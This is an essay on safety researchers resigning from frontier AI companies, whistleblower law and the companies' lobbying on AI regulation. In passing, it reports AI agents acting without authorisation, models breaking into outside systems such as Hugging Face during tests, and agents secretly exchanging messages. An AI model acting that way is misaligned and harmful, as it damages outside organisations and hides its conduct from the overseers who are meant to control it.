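David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on 3 October 2026 in an essay for The Atlantic, saying that the time for trial and error was over. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. After three and a half years, he wrote, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

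Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment," OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees some failures, and that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. His chief example was the attack on Hugging Face. He also thought that OpenAI rushed "from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

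He wanted frontier companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he did not think new rules or laws would be enough without a change of culture. This was perhaps his most discouraging point, because he had spent years writing such rules.

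An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to." This had some truth to it, since OpenAI's second pause had ended only two days before the essay appeared. The News International reported that the company had also warned more than 100 institutions about its agents' unauthorised activity.

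Around the same time, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Five days after Robinson's essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. The extra reviews OpenAI announced in November are closer to the layers of protection Robinson wanted, but the company presented them as lessons from its own incidents.

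## What a resignation is evidence of

When a safety researcher publicly leaves an AI company, outsiders may take it as a warning from someone who knows more than they do. It could also be an ordinary change of job, a dispute over strategy or status, or a sign that the researcher raised a problem internally and got nowhere. Several of these can be true at once, as when Jan Leike left OpenAI. He had failed to get the computing power the company promised his team, he warned publicly about its priorities, and he joined a competitor within about two weeks.

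### What the person knew and wanted

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, so he had seen the rushed work he complained about. In his warning, Jacob Coxon objected mainly to the race between companies, which anyone can observe, and he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

Even Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade does not have to depend on secret information. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, where the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI at 10%. Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence of what some well-informed people believe about the industry, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was hiding something.

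Career motives are most plausible when someone founds or joins a competitor, because criticising the old employer helps promote the new one. They fit less well for Coxon, who left the industry, and for Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck.

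Disputes over status are hard to separate from disputes over safety. When a safety team loses computing power to a product launch, it loses influence and has less to work with, so its leader can resent the decision and still be right about the safety concern.

A resignation may also mean that internal channels failed, as Timnit Gebru suggested when she told Google colleagues to stop writing documents. This explanation fits Coxon's resignation poorly, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and no internal hotline could have ended a race between companies.

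Employers usually offer their own interpretation of a resignation. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), recounts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* a September interview in which Dario Amodei said that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Other resignation letters support almost any interpretation. In the letter he posted as *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma tells his colleagues that "there is so much here that inspires" him, and he introduced the letter by announcing a period of silence.

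### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. A complaint is also more effective if the person making it can credibly threaten to leave.

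Hirschman's less obvious point was that exit can protect a badly run organisation. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have complained the loudest had they stayed. In one of his examples, the most dissatisfied customers of Nigeria's state railway moved their goods to lorries. The railway lost its sharpest critics but suffered little financially because it could rely on public money.

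Suppose 8 of the 20 people on a safety team would object to a rushed release. If 5 of them resign in protest, only 3 of the remaining 15 would object to the next one, so the share of objectors falls from 40% to 20%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when, by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, the number of staff working on AGI's risks fell by nearly half.

Some worried employees who leave one AI company join another. This may partly explain why Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. If so, dissent has grown at Anthropic, which was already the most worried company, and shrunk at OpenAI, its main competitor.

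Threatening to resign has worked better than resigning. In November 2023 more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together, and they got their chief executive back within days. Safety researchers are a small minority, and they usually leave one at a time, after managers have made the decision they object to.

Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. An employee who leaves an AI company still has to live with the effects of its models, and so has a reason to keep trying to change the company from outside.

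### How much a resignation should change an outsider's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI company has a serious safety problem that outsiders cannot see. If it has one, there is a 60% chance that somebody will publicly resign over safety. If it doesn't, the chance of such a resignation is 30%, because people also resign over general fears about AI or because they misjudge what they see.

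Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would have a serious problem, and 180 of those would have a public resignation. Of the 700 without a serious problem, 210 would also have a public resignation. So 180 of the 390 companies with a resignation, or about 46%, have a serious problem. In this example, a resignation raises the probability of a serious problem from 30% to 46%, but the company is still slightly more likely not to have one.

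Now suppose somebody gives up most of their wealth to speak. This is rarer, with a 20% chance at a company with a serious problem and a 2% chance at one without. It would happen at 60 of the 300 companies with a problem and 14 of the 700 without one, so the estimated chance of a serious problem rises to 60 out of 74, or about 81%.

| What outsiders see | Chance if there is a serious problem | Chance if there isn't | Estimate afterwards |
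| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public safety resignation | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| No public safety resignation | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Someone gives up most of their wealth to speak | 20% | 2% | 81% |

The sacrifice is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely at a company with a problem as at one without, while an ordinary resignation is only twice as likely. The closest real case is Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. His expectation that he would lose most of his family's wealth is what matters, even though he kept his equity in the end.

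The 2% is the weakest number in the example. Giving up a fortune shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken, and some would do it because of what they believe about AI in general. If this happened at 10% rather than 2% of companies without a serious problem, the estimate would be 46%, the same as for an ordinary resignation.

### Several departures from one team

If three people resigned for independent reasons, the estimate would rise from 30% to 46%, then to 63%, then to 77%. But members of one team read the same documents, hear the same rumours and influence each other. One departure can also cause the next, because the team loses its leader or the company breaks the team up.

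Suppose that after the first resignation, a close colleague has an 80% chance of following if there is a serious problem and a 70% chance if there isn't. The second resignation then raises the estimated probability of a serious problem only from 46% to about 49%.

Benton left Anthropic before Coxon did, so Coxon's resignation did not cause his. But he had planned to explain his departure later, and wrote when he did because of Coxon. The public therefore got two warnings in a week from decisions that were at least partly separate.

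Staff who stay also draw on the same sources. Hubinger, posting as evhub, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He thanks Benton, Leike and Samuel Marks, among others, for discussions and comments. When several of them later voice similar fears, they are partly repeating conclusions they reached together.

Similar complaints from different teams and years are better evidence than a single complaint. Leike in 2024 and Robinson in 2026 held different jobs at OpenAI, and both said the company had put launches ahead of safety. Others who knew the work of Leike's team supported his complaint about computing power.

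### Which departures become public

A company can expect more resignations as it grows, even if nothing else changes. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year, a company with 500 staff has about a 39% chance of at least one such resignation. With 5,000 staff, the chance is over 99%. At that size, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a single resignation. They would learn more from the resignation rate or from who is leaving.

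Contracts that forbid criticism make silence less informative. Suppose such contracts cut the chances in the example from 60% and 30% to 6% and 3%. Someone who speaks anyway still raises the estimate to 46%, but a year without a resignation lowers it only from 30% to 29%, compared with 20% when people are free to speak. The calm at OpenAI before May 2024 was therefore poor evidence that its staff were content.

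Press coverage adds a further distortion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023. He attributes the greater attention to Coxon's warning mainly to Coxon's reach and the political moment, not to a new argument. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that the companies' chief executives kept the story going by calling for a slowdown. A reader who followed only the headlines would have concluded that the danger had suddenly increased in September 2026.

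Who leaves also depends on competitors' job offers. A worried researcher with a good offer may go, while an equally worried colleague without one stays. Arrivals are evidence too, but they get much less attention. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied how AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers, announced his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Anyone who took his arrival as a sign of confidence in the company would have to explain why Coxon's departure wasn't a sign of a lack of confidence. The two men may simply have had different views about where they could help.

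Staff who stay are not necessarily satisfied. Marks said that concern rises with seniority at the companies, so many of the most worried people evidently still work there. They may be waiting for stock to vest or trying to improve things, or they may have given up on stopping the race. Coxon described colleagues who concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

### Staff retention

Retention figures avoid some of these problems because they count everyone, including people who leave quietly. The *State of Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, used employment histories from public sources such as professional profiles to compare the share of employees still at each company two years after joining.

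| Company | Still there after two years |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

For xAI, the departure of half its co-founders is only a rough guide, because founders are not typical employees.

SignalFire also found that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. This is consistent with people who care about safety preferring Anthropic, but also with engineers wanting stock in a smaller company whose value was rising quickly.

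The figures do not separate safety researchers from salespeople, or people who resigned over principle from those who took better offers or were dismissed. A company that keeps 80% of its employees could lose most of a 20-person safety team with little change in its overall figure. The figures also predate the 2026 incidents and Anthropic's listing, so they are a poor guide to how staff feel now.

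### What whistleblower law protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some legal protection to employees who want to report a danger without resigning. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

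The company may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A large developer must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. This should make boards less dependent on the chief executive for information.

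The protection has large gaps. It does not cover contractors or employees in other roles, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It also does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or on X. Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Early warnings are the hardest to bring under the law. An OpenAI employee who told the attorney general in May 2026 that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages might have struggled to show a specific and substantial danger at that point.

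Securities law gives limited protection to employees who raise concerns. Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on investors. An employee with evidence that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety tests would have a stronger claim than one who thought the tests were inadequate.

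The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, would go further. It would protect people nationwide who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even one that is not catastrophic. It would also cover contractors, and employees could not sign these rights away. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to the authorities or inside the company, but not to journalists.

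Senator Chuck Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had urged the Senate's health and labour committee to support the bill. It argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI workers from reporting even to Congress. But PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the bill in that committee in July 2026. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list dated 3 August, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. If the whistleblower bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

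### Leaving or staying

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio called on researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he does not condemn those who stay. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, must get there before somebody worse does.

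Bengio admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, and he suspects that others are doing the same. He has a stake in his advice, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero also makes his advice more practical, since people who leave have somewhere to go.

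The simplest argument for staying is that the company will carry on regardless. It can replace a researcher who leaves, perhaps with someone less worried, and the remaining staff lose a colleague who would have objected. Safety researchers inside a company can study models before the public sees them. But Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for the British government's AI institute, found this advantage smaller than he had expected. He had assumed most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a developer, and in *Reflections on AISI* he calls that "a bad take."

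The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case against leaving, which he framed as opposition to "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If the race continues, he wants the most careful companies to be in front, with as many worried employees as possible, so that they can use their lead to make AI safer. He argues that urging those employees to quit would damage this fallback plan and could even make a pause less likely.

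Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is the need for a fallback, but that a moderate amount of quitting would probably help even if no pause comes. He argues that public resignations clearly raise the alarm, and that some people can leave while others work inside. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks it amounts in practice to the same plan as open nationalism about AI, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to stay ahead.

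Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is for the most careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as accepting the risk that they will not agree. The risk is substantial because Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models only in narrow circumstances.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a particular employee does. Someone who makes models more capable adds directly to the race and has the weakest case for staying. A researcher who tests models for deception has a better case, though Bengio's point about shipping still applies, because good safety work can remove the last obstacle to a release. The effect of leaving also varies widely. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios, but the next researcher with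 the same message will probably get far fewer.

Hubinger has chosen to stay at Anthropic and speak publicly. When he joined in January 2023, he wrote as evhub that the company's strategy seemed reasonable, but that he was "quite uncertain." In his 2025 essay, he judged current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. By September 2026, he was publicly endorsing Coxon's warning. Stanciuc thinks Hubinger and Coxon weighed the same argument for staying in the race and reached opposite conclusions.

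His position addresses part of Hirschman's worry, because a senior critic remains inside and the public still hears the criticism. It also carries a danger Hirschman described, that people who stay can always tell themselves things would be worse without them. Amodei did cite the need for better alignment as a reason for delaying Anthropic's next model in November. Hubinger may have helped bring that about, but nobody outside the company can tell.

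## What the companies say and lobby for

In 2024 most frontier AI companies told California not to turn safety promises into law. By December 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called on the same day for strict limits on their own industry, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The companies' lobbying in the two years between suggests something more complicated than a change of mind, although a company that trusts its own rules has little reason to ask for a law.

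### Two California bills

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta, which gave its models away, feared liability for what other people did with them. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI.

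Anthropic first asked for amendments. The bill's sponsor accepted many of them, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), summarises a post by Dario Amodei about his part in this. He thought a veto was almost certain unless one large AI company was at least neutral. He sketched several alternative designs for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor.

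The amendments weakened the bill, so they also served Anthropic's interests. But if the company had only wanted to avoid regulation, it could have opposed the bill, as its competitors did, with no downside.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required much less than SB 1047. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That is close to what they had promised in Seoul, so resistance to SB 53 is more telling than resistance to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed up to European rules or an agreement with a federal agency.

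| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state laws | EU code of practice (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules, but drafted a narrower override in 2026 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted other rules to count instead | Asked for it in 2025 | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No prominent position of its own | Asked for it in 2025 | Signed |
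| Meta | Opposed | Funded a political committee in California | Campaigns against state AI laws | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

The EU code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It still has to obey the Act and must show its compliance another way.

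### Federal override and election money

A federal law that overrides state AI laws would help companies that operate nationwide by giving them one set of rules. It would also void SB 53 and similar laws, and if the federal rules were weak or missing, the companies would be back to regulating themselves. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a federal standard. Amodei argued against the plan in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

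AI companies and their investors then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That same month, Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The pledged and planned spending by opponents of state laws was about eight times Anthropic's contribution, though these figures are from early in the campaign.

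According to 凤凰网, Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted to counter Leading the Future. He says that after SB 53 passed, the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also believes it played a key part in passing Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country, though state lawmakers might divide the credit differently.

### Which promises are now law

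SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. Together, the two laws cover most of what the companies promised in 2023 and 2024. The table lists the duties for the largest developers.

| Former promise | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a safety framework | Must publish one and follow it | Signatories of the code must give theirs to the AI Office |
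| Report on each new model | Must publish a report by the time of release | Signatories must send a report to the AI Office |
| Use outside testers | Must disclose how far it used them | Signatories must use them in most cases |
| Protect model weights | Must describe its protections in the framework | Must have adequate cybersecurity |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
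| Stop when safeguards fall short | Only if its own framework requires this | Must reduce the most serious risks, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with $10 billion in sales could therefore be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its sales, for one violation in California. Such a company would probably worry more about the publicity from a Californian case than about the fine.

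SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but lets the company decide what to promise in it. The company can weaken the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent this. OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the document it wrote to comply with SB 53.

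SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it involved that kind of deception. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, he relied on older laws.

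SB 53 gives whistleblowers more protection than any company had promised in its framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can now face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow its framework, as well as for breaching it.

### The European inquiries

The first test of the European rules concerns the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information in October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the requests to AI developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the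 models ran in environments they could not break out of.

The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings that month or in January, and said it wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations in the EU.

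OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. If those lawyers are right, the toughest law on frontier AI does not apply at the stage when the models did the most visible damage. The companies' own rules would then be the main protection at that stage in Europe, as they are in most places.

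### Calls for a slowdown, and a promise to self-police

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic adopted the first of these on its own. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

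This was another change of position for OpenAI. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

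PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the CEOs' warnings as "slamming into political intransigence" in Washington. On 29 September President Trump instead got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding." It asks each company for four kinds of safety check, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent directors. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, in short, companies are to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

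Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility." The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. For now, the accord is voluntary, like the promises companies made to the Biden White House in 2023.

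### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

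Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft much weaker, mainly in how it treats evaluators and how it would stop a model.

Both bills require independent evaluators to check a company's models. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for these evaluators and lets them certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company under review could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Dean Ball's plan for private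 regulators has the same risk, but he would at least license them.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. If an evaluator found that a new model could help design a deadly virus, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to build its own case, and the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," pointed out that it does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

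Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, which is strange given that Anthropic expects AI to change so quickly. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

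Anthropic has described the draft in different ways. After the leak, a spokesperson said it represented the company's published policy framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, called it a translation of existing ideas for a few congressional offices that had asked to see them as a bill. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei wrote in his December post that the text was not even a first draft of a full bill and that he had never read it. He accepted responsibility for presenting it in a form people could mistake for one.

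His explanation is plausible, because Anthropic involved its chief executive in SB 1047 and would probably have done so again if it had seriously wanted this bill passed. But it fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a draft given to legislators becomes a starting point for negotiation even if its drafters want more. Anthropic was still circulating the draft in September, the month Amodei called for a slowdown.

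Hashim suspects that the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of the government. The Defense Department had punished the company for keeping limits on military use of its models, so Anthropic has good reason not to want officials to block a model at will. A court hearing would protect it from such abuse, but would equally protect a careless developer.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei outlined a stricter law in the essay announcing Anthropic's training delay. He proposed five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limits might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training, which the October draft did not allow.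 He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Amodei warned in the essay that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The warning is striking because his own company has perhaps the most elaborate system of self-regulation in the industry.

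Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Some on the left share this concern. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a September article in the left-leaning New Republic, argued that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that politicians increasingly saw AI executives as a liability.

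### What the lobbying says about motives

The companies may sincerely believe that self-regulation fails when they compete. Like companies A and B in the invented race, they could all gain from a law that punished early release, so self-interest would be enough reason to want one. Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation best, because it supported SB 1047 and SB 53 when most competitors did not, and spent money on the same cause. It voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would impose on everyone. This is roughly what one would expect from a company willing to slow down but afraid to do it alone.

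However, companies risk little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so the calls of September 2026 are weaker evidence than the positions companies took on bills that were close to passing. On those bills, OpenAI and Google usually wanted less regulation or asked for federal rules that did not yet exist.

This record fits better with companies trying to shape rules they have come to expect. OpenAI's latest turn came after its models had attacked Hugging Face and several states had begun to investigate the company. A company in that position may prefer a single federal law that it helped write to several state laws written without its help. Anthropic's October draft and its amendments to SB 1047 also fit this explanation. A company can sincerely want a law while trying to shape it, and legislators need technical advice from somebody. The problem is that outsiders saw the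 October draft only because someone leaked it.

Sacks's charge implies that the companies also want to hold back competitors, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that they may want to block new ones. Some of Amodei's proposals would hold back competitors. If every company must wait equally long between models, the leader tends to stay ahead. Export controls hurt Chinese developers by design. A power to block releases would also heavily burden companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. 凤凰网 reports that critics of Amodei's December post accused him of wanting to suppress such models because they threaten Anthropic's business.

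Other facts don't fit this charge well. A company trying to shut out competitors would want expensive licences and strict evaluators, but Anthropic's draft had neither. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most start-ups avoid them. Altman and Musk also backed Amodei's September call, and neither wants to preserve Anthropic's lead.

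Fear of competition and a wish to control the details together explain Anthropic's behaviour better than a plan to cripple its rivals. The wish to shape the rules better explains OpenAI's behaviour, because its position has changed so often. Meta fits none of these explanations well. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and paid to elect industry-friendly politicians, as a company would if it thought its own rules were enough or wanted to be free to change them.

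Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Amodei has promised to lobby personally at the state and federal levels. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's position on licences for evaluators, which the company left out of its own draft, would then be a good test of what it wants.
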